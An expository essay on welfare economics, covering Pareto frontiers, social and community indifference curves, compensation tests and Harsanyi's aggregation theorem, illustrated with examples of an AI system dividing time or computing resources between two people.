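# Pareto frontiers and social indifference curves as a way to aggregate individual welfare in AI systems

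## Each person's welfare as a separate objective

Welfare economics studies whether one state of society is better than another for the people who live in it. Two of its tools are the Pareto frontier and the social indifference curve. A Pareto frontier shows the achievable combinations of individual welfare in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A social indifference curve shows the combinations of individual welfare that count as equally good for the group. Economists developed both between the 1890s and the 1950s, mainly to judge markets and public policy. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since encountered the same kind of problem, because an AI system often affects many people at once and what helps one of them may harm another.

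Developers usually give a system a single number to maximise. If they instead treat each person's welfare as a separate objective, they keep one number per person and delay combining them, so that the people who must decide can first see the choices.

### The attainable set and its frontier

Suppose an AI system divides a day's working time between two people, Ana and Ben. If Ana gets a share x of the time, her welfare is 100x and Ben's is 50(1−x), so an hour of the system's help does twice as much for Ana as for Ben. The example assumes that both numbers are on the same scale, so that ten units for Ana are the same amount of welfare as ten for Ben. This assumption is contested, but it makes the definitions easier to understand.

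A policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation, which here means how it divides its day. Every policy produces a welfare vector, a list with one number per person. An even split yields (50, 25), with Ana's welfare first. The attainable set contains every welfare vector that some available policy can produce. If the system works the whole day, these vectors lie on a straight line from (0, 50) to (100, 0). If it stands idle for part of the day, they lie below the line. For example, spending 40% of the day on each person and 20% idle yields (40, 20). If a is Ana's welfare and b is Ben's, the attainable set is the triangle of non-negative vectors with a + 2b ≤ 100.

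A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Splitting the idle time in the last case is a Pareto improvement because it moves Ana and Ben from (40, 20) to (50, 25). The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable vectors that allow no such improvement. In the example it is the line a + 2b = 100, along which Ana loses two units for every unit Ben gains.

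A weaker version of the condition rules out only vectors from which everybody could gain at once. In the example, both versions give the same line, because the system can always share idle time between both people. They differ if Ana's tasks run out after 60% of the day, so that her welfare cannot exceed 60. The triangle then has a vertical edge from (60, 0) to (60, 20). At (60, 10), the system leaves a fifth of the day unused. This point is weakly efficient because Ana is already at her maximum, so no policy makes both people better off. But the system could double Ben's welfare without reducing Ana's. "Pareto frontier" here always means the stronger version, which excludes this point.

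Computer scientists use the word "weak" differently. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) define one vector as weakly dominating another if it is at least as high in every entry, so every vector weakly dominates itself. It dominates the other vector if it is also higher in at least one entry. Dominance is therefore the same as a Pareto improvement, and their "Pareto front" is the strong frontier.

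### Where the highest curve touches the frontier

The points (100, 0), (50, 25) and (0, 50) are all on the frontier, which doesn't rank them. Choosing among them requires a welfare function, which turns a welfare vector into one number to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the general form as W(U1(x), …, Un(x)), where x is the state of society (not Ana's share of the day) and Ui(x) is person i's utility in that state. The product a × b will serve as an illustration, though people with other moral views would choose a different formula.

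A social indifference curve is the set of welfare vectors to which a welfare function gives the same value. The table lists seven ways to use the day.

| Ana's share | Ben's share | Idle | Welfare vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | (100, 0) | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | (80, 10) | 800 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | (50, 25) | 1,250 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | (20, 40) | 800 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | (0, 50) | 0 |
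| 40% | 40% | 20% | (40, 20) | 800 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | (45, 22.5) | 1,012.5 |

Three of these vectors have a product of 800, so they lie on the same indifference curve. On a diagram with Ana's welfare on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, this curve bends towards the origin and crosses the frontier at (80, 10) and (20, 40). Between these points the frontier lies above the curve, so the system can achieve a higher product. As the product increases, the curve moves outwards and the crossing points get closer together, until at 1,250 the curve only touches the frontier, at (50, 25). No attainable vector lies on a higher curve, so (50, 25) is the best attainable vector under this welfare function. Algebra gives the same answer, since the product along the frontier is 5,000x(1−x), which is highest at x = 1/2.

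At the point of contact, the curve and the frontier both have a slope of minus one half. Because the slopes are equal, shifting time between Ana and Ben cannot raise the product. A further hundredth of the day is worth 1 unit to Ana or 0.5 to Ben. At (50, 25), an extra unit for Ana raises the product by 25 and an extra unit for Ben raises it by 50, so the hundredth adds 25 whoever receives it. *The Paretian System*, from the HET Website, an online history of economic thought, derives the general condition that, in an economy with many households, an extra unit of any good at the social optimum adds the same amount to social welfare whichever household receives it.

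In general, the best point lies on the highest indifference curve that reaches the attainable set, but the curve and the frontier need not have equal slopes there. If the welfare function adds the two numbers, its indifference curves are straight lines of slope minus one, and the highest one that reaches the triangle meets it at the corner (100, 0). Equal slopes also don't guarantee that a point is the best. The frontier must slope downwards, but as HET Website points out, it need not bulge outwards, and on an irregular frontier a curve can have the same slope as the frontier where they meet, even far from the best point.

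That point is on the frontier if the welfare function rises with every Pareto improvement, because any point off the frontier has a Pareto improvement with a higher value. The product has this property as long as neither person's welfare is zero.

### Efficient points are not equally good

Points on the frontier can differ in social value, so the frontier should not be read as an indifference curve, even though both are downward-sloping lines on the same axes. For example, (100, 0) and (50, 25) are both efficient, but their products are 0 and 1,250. Moving from one efficient point to another always hurts someone, but that does not make the points equally good. Efficiency guarantees only that no welfare is wasted. An inefficient vector can even be better than an efficient one. By the product, (45, 22.5), which wastes a tenth of the day, scores 1,012.5, while (80, 10), which uses the whole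 day, scores 800. Choosing either is still a mistake, since (50, 25) was available and scores higher than both.

The frontier and the curves also change for different reasons. If engineers make the system twice as useful to Ben, the frontier moves out to a + b = 100 and the curves stay the same. If someone comes to believe that the worse off deserve more priority, their curves change shape and the frontier stays where it is.

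In the example, one welfare function, a + 2b, does make the two lines coincide. It equals 100 everywhere on the frontier, so giving the whole day to Ana, giving it all to Ben and every split in between count as equally good. Someone could hold that view, but they would have to claim that a unit of welfare matters twice as much when it is Ben's, and efficiency does not support that claim.

### Pareto, Bergson and Samuelson

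The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accused Vilfredo Pareto of a version of this confusion. The utilitarians had defined the social optimum as the state with the greatest sum of individual utilities. Pareto rejected adding utility across people. For him, utility only represented the order in which one person ranks bundles of goods, and he renamed it "ophelimity". According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Welfare Economics*, his work of 1896–1897 defined a social optimum as a position from which no change could make everybody better off, which is the weak version of the condition.

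Pareto later congratulated himself on seeing that a competitive market reaches a Pareto-optimal position. According to the HET Website, Wicksell replied that there are infinitely many such positions, and that the one the market reaches is the social optimum only by luck.

By the 1930s economists disagreed about how their field should handle the choice among efficient positions. Lionel Robbins argued that the choice was a value judgment and therefore lay outside economic science. Abram Bergson, in 1938, and then Paul Samuelson agreed that it was a value judgment but thought economists could still analyze it. In their view, an economist could take a value judgment as given, express it as a function of everyone's utility, and work out which position it selects. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) describe Bergson's function as a culmination of the "new welfare economics", a 1930s movement that tried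 to evaluate policy without comparing different people's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Bergson and Samuelson slightly apart from the movement because they wanted complete rankings of social states, as the utilitarians had, but used only the information about individual preferences that the movement allowed.

The frontier in the diagram has a separate origin. Maurice Allais described it in 1943 as a surface of maximum yield. Samuelson hinted at the idea in 1947 and drew the frontier explicitly in 1950.

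### From cost and speed to people

Engineers have used frontiers in multi-objective optimisation, the search for good compromises between conflicting aims. For a long time, these aims were mostly features of one task. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a traveller who weighs time against cost and a wind turbine that wears out faster the more power it produces. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Designers usually combine all the aims into one reward, watch how the system behaves, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that designers see only the few compromises they happen to try, and that engineers end up making trade-offs that somebody else should make, such as a government that has to manage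 a reservoir.

The reservoir example goes partway toward treating each person's welfare as a separate objective. Its objectives are physical quantities, the water released and the level of the lake, but farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want protection from floods. Weighing irrigation against flood protection therefore means weighing the farmers' interests against those of the people on the shore.

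Later work assigns the objectives to people instead of physical quantities. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) studies a system with several stakeholders, each with a separate reward function. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022), the system collects a vector of rewards and maximises the expected value of a welfare function of the long-run totals. The objectives can also represent users in the work of Siddique and colleagues.

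The time-sharing example fits this set-up with little change if the day is divided into 100 slots. A slot spent on Ana's work earns the reward vector (1, 0), and a slot spent on Ben's earns (0, 0.5). If Ana gets a share x of the slots, the day's rewards total 100x for her and 50(1−x) for Ben. In the general model, chance affects the outcome and a discount factor shrinks later rewards, so the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its reward vectors. Siddique and colleagues note that these values rank policies only partially, since one policy may be better for one user and worse for another, and that choosing between such policies requires further information about priorities.

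A single traveller can supply that information herself. She can choose between the fast, expensive route and the slow, cheap one according to her own preferences, because she bears both the cost and the delay. No one person bears the consequences for both Ana and Ben. The mathematics is the same for people as for routes, but a weight that described one person's preferences now expresses a judgment about the claims of two people.

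### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

Suppose Ana operates the system and cares only about her own work. She will set x = 1, and the result, (100, 0), lies on the Pareto frontier, so a system can be Pareto efficient even if it ignores Ben.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark learns of this and carries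 on, only social alignment has failed, since the system did what he wanted at other people's expense. If he is instead dismayed by the same result, direct alignment has failed as well, because he gave the system too narrow a statement of his own goals.

In Korinek and Balwit's benchmark, "ideal social alignment", society has a complete ranking of all the relevant options and operates the AI system itself. A welfare function would then represent society's ranking, as a utility function represents a single operator's. They do not think this benchmark is attainable, because people disagree and no general method combines individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking without making somebody a dictator. A welfare function may also leave out moral considerations that do not concern outcomes, and a badly chosen one does harm even when it is well intended.

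In practice, then, they count a system as socially aligned as long as its choices respect those rankings on which society broadly agrees. This is less demanding than maximising the sum of welfare over everyone affected. For example, a company's system may seriously harm a rival by taking its customers and still be socially aligned, because society accepts competition within the law.

If Ana and Ben each care only about their own welfare, they agree that (50, 25) is better than (40, 20), but disagree about whether (80, 10) is better than (20, 40). Korinek and Balwit's standard does not determine which of the last two outcomes the system should choose. They accept that society may sometimes be content to leave such a choice to the operator. When it is not, they consider resolving the conflict a task for governance.

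## Community indifference curves over goods

The indifference curves in the example of the shared working day had welfare on both axes. Welfare is hard to observe, but anyone who allocates goods can count them. So economists have also drawn indifference curves with total quantities of goods on the axes, as though the whole community were a single shopper. Strict conditions must hold before we can conclude that a community on a higher curve is better off.

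### The smallest bundles for given welfare levels

A person's indifference curve joins the bundles of goods that they like equally. Shafer (2018), in *Community Indifference Curves*, credits the version for communities to the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who published it in a 1942 paper on tariffs. The method fixes a welfare level for each person, then finds the smallest total bundles of goods that would let everyone reach their level.

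Suppose there are two goods, X and Y, and the chosen levels are a for Ana and b for Ben. Write X_A for the amount of X that Ana receives, and so on. For a given total amount Y of the second good, the problem is:

minimise X_A + X_B

subject to U_A(X_A, Y_A) ≥ a, U_B(X_B, Y_B) ≥ b and Y_A + Y_B ≤ Y,

where U_A and U_B give each person's welfare and no quantity is negative. The answer is the least X that will do. Solving the problem again for every value of Y traces out the community indifference curve for the welfare vector (a, b). Everyone's welfare stays the same along this curve while the goods change, whereas along a social indifference curve the welfare vector itself changes.

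The construction has Pareto efficiency built in. If a bundle is on the curve for (a, b), then (a, b) must be on the Pareto frontier for that bundle. Otherwise a different division of the same goods could make Ana better off without making Ben worse off, and the community could give up some of the goods and still provide a and b.

Just, Hueth and Schmitz build the curve geometrically in *Pareto optimality and the Pareto criterion*. They hold Ana's indifference curve still, turn Ben's diagram upside down, and slide it so that his curve keeps touching hers while the axes stay parallel. The origin of Ben's diagram traces the community curve, because its horizontal and vertical distances from Ana's origin measure the total of each good. Where two smooth curves touch, Ana and Ben are willing to swap X for Y at the same rate, so neither can gain by further trade.

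### Curves that cross

Suppose the community has 10 units each of goods X and Y. Ana's welfare is X + 2Y and Ben's is 2X + Y. If Ana owns everything, the welfare vector is (30, 0), and the community curve through (10, 10) is the line X + 2Y = 30. If Ben owns everything, the vector is (0, 30) and the curve is 2X + Y = 30. The two lines cross at (10, 10).

If the total changes to 6 units of X and 13 of Y, this is an improvement on the first curve, since 6 + 26 = 32, but a loss on the second, since 12 + 13 = 25. The total quantities of goods alone therefore don't show whether the community is better off.

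Community indifference curves can cross, unlike those of a single consumer who has consistent tastes and prefers more to less. They can cross because each curve belongs to a different distribution of welfare, and many curves pass through the same bundle of goods.

Whether switching from (10, 10) to (6, 13) can make both people better off depends on how the first bundle is divided. The efficient way to divide (10, 10) so that both have equal utility is to give Ana all the Y and Ben all the X, which gives each of them 20. With Ana's utility listed first, the Pareto frontier for this bundle runs in straight lines from (30, 0) to (20, 20) and then to (0, 30). The frontier for (6, 13) runs from (32, 0) to (26, 12) and then to (0, 25). The two frontiers cross at about (23.3, 13.3). Some division of the new bundle makes both people better off if Ana starts above 23.3 on the first frontier, but not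 if she starts below it.

### When a community can count as one consumer

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, observed that economists used community curves widely, and proved that in general no single set of them is valid for every distribution. But he also found that a community does behave like one consumer if somebody continually redistributes the goods to maximise a welfare function. The value of each total bundle is then the highest social welfare that any division of it can provide, and the curves that join bundles of equal value do not cross. His example is a family whose members have different tastes but share what they have according to a common view of what each should get.

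If the welfare function is the product of Ana's and Ben's welfare, the best division of (10, 10) gives them welfare of (20, 20), with a product of 400. The best division of (6, 13) gives them (25, 12.5), with a product of 312.5, so the community should prefer (10, 10). If the welfare function were instead a weighted sum in which Ana's welfare counted three times as much as Ben's, the best division of either bundle would give her everything, and (6, 13) would rank higher, with a sum of 96 against 90. The ranking of the bundles therefore depends on the choice of weights. It also depends on someone carrying out the redistribution. If Ana keeps everything, the product is zero for both bundles.

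William Gorman looked for conditions on people's preferences that would make redistribution unnecessary. His condition concerns Engel curves, which show how a person's purchases of a good change with income when prices are fixed. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state the result, total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with the same slope. Whoever receives an extra pound then buys the same additional goods with it, so moving money between people leaves total demand unchanged. Gorman also showed that the preferences of the imaginary consumer who represents the group can then be used to judge welfare as well as to predict demand.

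Ana and Ben fail this condition. If X and Y cost the same, Ana spends every extra pound on Y and Ben spends every extra pound on X, so their Engel curves are straight but have different slopes. If Ben had Ana's tastes, the curve through (10, 10) would be X + 2Y = 30 however they divided the goods. Gorman's condition allows some differences, such as a fixed amount of X that Ben needs before he spends as Ana does. It is still very demanding, as Cherchye and colleagues point out, since it has to hold for every good and every person.

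### The compensation test

Most policies help some people and harm others, so the Pareto condition alone can rarely justify them. Adding up the gains and losses requires weights, and Hicks (1939) argued in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that economists had no reason to choose one set of weights over another, even equal weights. He compared adding up gains and losses to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles.

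Hicks adopted a solution that Nicholas Kaldor had proposed earlier the same year. A change counts as an improvement if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. In *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Feldman recounts Kaldor's example, the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough that the buyers could have compensated the landowners. He considered whether they should do so a political question, on which an economist had no special authority.

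The test needs only each person's own ranking of bundles, so it seems to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. But Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and, once it is made, its reversal can pass too. Three states of Ana and Ben's community illustrate how this happens.

| State | Total goods (X, Y) | Ana's goods | Ben's goods | Welfare vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
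| P | (10, 10) | 8 X, 10 Y | 2 X | (28, 4) |
| Q | (6, 13) | 5 Y | 6 X, 8 Y | (10, 20) |
| R | (9, 9) | 9 Y | 9 X | (18, 18) |

A move from P to Q benefits Ben and harms Ana. In Q, Ben could give Ana 2 units of X and 8 of Y, which would restore her welfare to 28 and leave his at 8, twice its level in P. The test therefore approves the move. But a move from Q back to P benefits Ana, and in P she could give Ben her 8 units of X. His welfare would return to 20, and hers would be 20 instead of the 10 she had in Q. The test therefore approves this move too.

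The contradiction arises because the test compares one division of the old goods with every possible division of the new ones. Ana is well off in P, and the new bundle is rich in Y, which suits a community in which she has most of the welfare. Ben is well off in Q, and the old bundle suits him.

To fix this, Scitovsky required that the change pass the test and its reversal fail. HET Website says this combines Kaldor's test with a separate one from Hicks, under which the losers must be unable to bribe the gainers to stay where they are. (Feldman reads Hicks as proposing the same test as Kaldor.) The double test no longer ranks P and Q against each other, but Gorman showed in 1955 that it can still give inconsistent results over three states. It ranks P above R and R above Q, but does not rank P above Q. It ranks P above R because the goods in P could give both people 20, while the goods in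 R could never give Ana 28. It ranks R above Q because Ana could give Ben 2 units of Y in R to produce (14, 20), while no division of the goods in Q gives both people 18.

Samuelson argued in 1950 that a comparison of two bundles must cover every way of dividing each one. His criterion ranks one bundle above another only if the first bundle's whole frontier lies outside the second's. The frontier for (10, 10) lies outside the frontier for (9, 9) but crosses the one for (6, 13), so the criterion does not rank (10, 10) against (6, 13). It avoids reversals and cycles but leaves many choices undecided, and Just and colleagues conclude that it gives policy-makers little practical help.

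A more basic objection is that nobody has to pay the compensation. The move from R to P passes even Scitovsky's double test, although it cuts Ben's welfare from 18 to 4 and raises Ana's from 18 to 28. The economist Ian Little objected in 1950 to this kind of case, in which the rich could compensate the poor but would not. Samuelson's criterion also ranks the goods in P above those in R, regardless of who receives them.

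HET Website sets out three replies. The first is that the gainers could be made to compensate the losers, but a fully compensated change is already a Pareto improvement, so the test adds nothing. The second, suggested by Hicks, is that people who lose from one change would gain from others if society applied the test consistently, though Little answered that nothing guarantees this. The third and most modest is that the test only identifies what is economically possible, and policy-makers must decide whether to make the change and whether to compensate the losers. This reply is sound, but it means that passing the test does not make a change an improvement.

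According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used the possibility of reversals to question the whole method of adding up a policy's costs and benefits in money. Feldman's account supports a narrower criticism, because money totals are consistent if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if people have identical tastes and spend the same share of income on each good at every income level. Benefit-cost studies usually assume that relative prices do not change, which is reasonable for a small project but much less so for a large one.

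### Allocating computing time by one curve

Suppose an AI system manages a computing cluster for Ana and Ben. Let X be hours on ordinary processors and Y hours on graphics processors. The budget will pay for either (10, 10) or (6, 13). If the system ranks these options by the aggregate curve X + 2Y = 30, it will choose (6, 13). That choice is right if Ana is to receive all the hours, but wrong if Ana and Ben each currently get 20 units of welfare, because no division of the new hours would keep both of them at 20 or above.

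If the system learns its curve from past usage, the curve will reflect the shares people had when the data were collected. If Ana was the heaviest user, total demand will closely resemble hers, and the system will buy more graphics processors. The old curve will no longer describe the group if the system later gives Ben a larger share. A system that applied the compensation test at each step could even move from P to Q and back, counting both moves as improvements.

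Asking users to bid does not remove the difficulty. Feldman describes a 1974 result by Robin Boadway about two efficient divisions of the same goods, with different relative prices. When society moves from one to the other, the gainer would be willing to pay more than the loser would need as compensation. The same is true of the move back, so the sum of the bids is positive in both directions. A system that approved every reallocation with a positive sum would approve both moves.

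A single community indifference curve is reliable if everyone would trade the two kinds of hours at the same fixed rate, since the cluster then effectively has only one good to allocate. But the curve doesn't show how to divide the hours, and twelve hours that all go to Ana may be worse than ten that she shares with Ben.

Otherwise the system should keep a separate welfare number for each user and choose the machines and their division together. It can compute a frontier for each purchase and take the outer boundary of the two. P and Q both lie inside this boundary, since (6, 13) can provide (28, 8) and (10, 10) can provide (20, 20). Just and colleagues note that a reversal cannot occur when at least one of the two states is on this outer boundary, because no available alternative would then justify leaving it. But the compensation test cannot rank two states on the boundary, such as (28,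 8) and (20, 20), so the system needs a welfare function to choose between them.

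## What the Pareto condition settles and what it leaves open

The simplest welfare function that can choose between (28, 8) and (20, 20) is a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's welfare by a welfare weight and adds the results. Efficiency supports adding up welfare less strongly than the close connection between weighted sums and the Pareto frontier suggests, and the Pareto condition behind this argument also has critics.

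### From weights to efficient points and back

If every weight is positive, any Pareto improvement raises the weighted sum. The attainable vector with the highest sum is therefore on the Pareto frontier, whatever the shape of the attainable set.

The reverse holds only if the attainable set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its vectors. A system that can choose between policies at random has a convex set if we count expected welfare. For example, tossing a fair coin between (100, 0) and (0, 50) gives (50, 25) on average. If the set isn't convex, efficient points where the frontier curves inward may not maximize any weighted sum.

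If the attainable set is convex, every efficient point e maximises some weighted sum of the two people's welfare, with neither weight negative. The vectors that are better than e for both people fill a quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is attainable. Since the quadrant and the attainable set are convex and do not overlap, a straight line separates them. The line must pass through e, because e is attainable and is also the corner of the quadrant. The line can be written as w_A a + w_B b = c, with the quadrant on the side where the sum is at least c. If Ana's weight were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the quadrant would push the sum below c. Moving up rules out a negative weight for the other person in the same way. Every attainable vector lies on the other side of the line, so its weighted sum is at most c. The sum at e is exactly c, so e maximises it.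 With more people, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and the argument is the same.

### A curved frontier and a straight one

Suppose the frontier for Ana's welfare a and Ben's welfare b is the quarter circle a² + b² = 100, with neither below zero. With weights of 0.6 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, the weighted sum is highest at (6, 8), where it is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. This follows because (a − 6)² + (b − 8)² cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives 12a + 16b ≤ a² + b² + 100, and the right-hand side is at most 200 on or inside the circle. Dividing by 20 gives 0.6a + 0.8b ≤ 10, with equality only at (6, 8).

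With equal weights, the chosen point is about (7.07, 7.07), where the unweighted total is 14.14 instead of 14. On this frontier, the ratio of the two welfare levels always equals the ratio of the weights, so a small change in the weights moves the chosen point only a little.

On the straight frontier of the time-sharing example, by contrast, maximizing the weighted sum gives one person the whole day for almost any choice of weights. If Ana gets a share x of the day, the sum is 100x·w_A + 50(1−x)·w_B, which rises steadily with x if Ana's weight is more than half of Ben's and falls steadily if it is less.

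| Ratio of weights (Ana : Ben) | Point picked on the quarter circle | Point picked on the straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (7.07, 7.07) | (100, 0) |
| 3 : 4 | (6, 8) | (100, 0) |
| 1 : 2 | (4.47, 8.94) | every split of the full day ties |
| 3 : 7 | (3.94, 9.19) | (0, 50) |

If the weights add up to one, the tie occurs at 1/3 for Ana and 2/3 for Ben, where the sum is 33.3 for every split. A weight of 0.34 for Ana gives her the whole day, and a weight of 0.33 gives her none of it. An engineer cannot get an even split by adjusting the weights, because even at the exact tie, (50, 25) scores no higher than (100, 0).

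An efficient point maximises some weighted sum of welfare, but choosing one is not evidence that welfare should be added up. A system that maximises the product of Ana's and Ben's welfare picks (50, 25) on the straight frontier, which also maximises a + 2b. On the quarter circle it picks (7.07, 7.07), which also maximises a + b. Each choice is the same as that of a system that adds up weighted welfare, but the weights change with the attainable outcomes.

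### A weight of zero

The supporting-line argument guarantees only that no weight is negative, and a weight of zero can lead the system to choose a point that isn't Pareto efficient. Suppose again that Ana's tasks run out after 60% of the day, so that the attainable set has a vertical edge from (60, 0) to (60, 20). If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0, every point on this edge has a weighted sum of 60. The system might choose (60, 0) and stand idle for 40% of the day, although it could help Ben without making Ana worse off. An operator who trains a system only on her own welfare gives everyone else a weight of zero.

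Banning zero weights would rule out some efficient points. On the quarter circle, (10, 0) is efficient, but any positive weight for Ben moves the choice away from it. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) consider letting such weights shrink towards zero. With two people, the limit of the chosen points is always efficient, but they give a three-person example in which it is not.

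Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in several rounds. In the case where Ana's tasks run out, the first round maximises her welfare and keeps the whole vertical edge. The second round maximises a sum with positive weights along that edge and picks (60, 20). They prove that a vector in a closed convex set is efficient exactly when some finite series of such rounds keeps it, with no negative weights in any round and only positive weights in the last. One round with positive weights can reach any efficient point if the attainable set has only flat sides, as it does when a system randomises among finitely many policies.

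### Harsanyi's theorem

Using the same weights in every choice is a much stronger commitment. The economist John Harsanyi derived it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, from three premises about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

The first premise is that each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list the theory's four axioms in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects and be transitive. Mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third must not change which is better. For any three prospects ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst must be better than the middle one, and another must be worse. A person whose ranking obeys these axioms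 ranks prospects by their expected utility, and gambles determine the utilities. For example, if Ana's best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst has a utility of 0, an outcome that is as good for her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7.

The second premise is that society's ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms. The third is the Pareto condition for prospects: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

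It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this in a few steps, on the assumption that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for the other. Let U(a, b) be society's utility when Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, with U(0, 0) = 0 and U(1, 1) = 1. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin:

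- In the first, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives them both 0.
- In the second, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b.

Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise society is too. Society compares expected utilities, so ½U(a, b) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b), and therefore U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b). Ana is also indifferent between an outcome with utility a and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben's utility is 0 throughout, society must be indifferent too, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, so if w stands for U(1, 0), society's utility is wa + (1 − w)b.

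Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss, because the second always leaves one person with their worst outcome. Critics such as Peter Diamond have disputed the premises on grounds of fairness under risk.

The three premises do not determine w, society's utility for the outcome in which Ana gets her best and Ben his worst. Any number strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies them. Harsanyi's original version of the Pareto condition required only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, which allows zero and even negative weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, add that the weights are unique only if people's utilities are sufficiently independent. If Ana and Ben always rank prospects alike, we cannot tell from society's choices how it divides the weight between them.

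Equal weights require a further principle, such as the impartiality principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare, so it presupposes a common scale for measuring different people's welfare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of the utility numbers are meaningful.

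*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to AI reward functions and concludes that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy. A system that gave Ana more weight whenever she was doing badly would violate one of the theorem's premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that even a ranking that only nearly satisfies the Pareto condition is close to a weighted sum.

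*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a way to train language models towards a population's average utility, and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify that target. The theorem supports a weighted sum, but the equal weights in an average are an additional assumption.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the sum come from people's preferences among gambles, and that the premises don't establish that these numbers measure how well off anyone is.

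Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ana and Ben each have 5 units of welfare, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If Ana has 16 and Ben has none, the sum is 4. Society then prefers a total welfare of 10 to a total of 16, even though it adds up utilities as the theorem requires. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

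John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter from 1991. Expected utility theory starts from a ranking, and many sets of numbers represent the same ranking. For convenience, economists choose a set whose expected values reproduce the ranking. With a different set, society's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of individual utilities, even though all the rankings would stay the same.

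Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a matter of terminology. He thought that if society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, it is utilitarian, and refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises this. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point but defends him anyway. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but "well-being" had no definite scale for measuring how much better. Similarly, "twice the size" has no definite meaning for boxes until we choose whether to measure height or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to choose the scale derived from preferences over gambles, and Sen had no independent quantity to contrast with it.

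Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent measure and try to meet it. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare numbers defined without reference to risk, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities from gambles. But for riskless outcomes it also follows the sum of the original welfare numbers. If enough combinations of welfare are possible, both can be true only if each person's welfare and utility are the same quantity apart from the choice of zero and unit. So anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of the original welfare numbers, though the weights may be unequal.

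The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about gambles. In the square-root case no such extension exists, because adding up welfare ranks some outcomes differently from adding up square roots. Sen could therefore accept the proof but reject the assumption. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) has a similar result, in which the utilities from gambles coincide with a measure built by comparing the sizes of improvements. The paper takes this as a reason to suspect that one of Harsanyi's axioms is too strong.

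A more direct way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to claim that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. This claim rules out the square root, but as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, it seems implausible at first. It implies that a comfortable life is no better than an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it.

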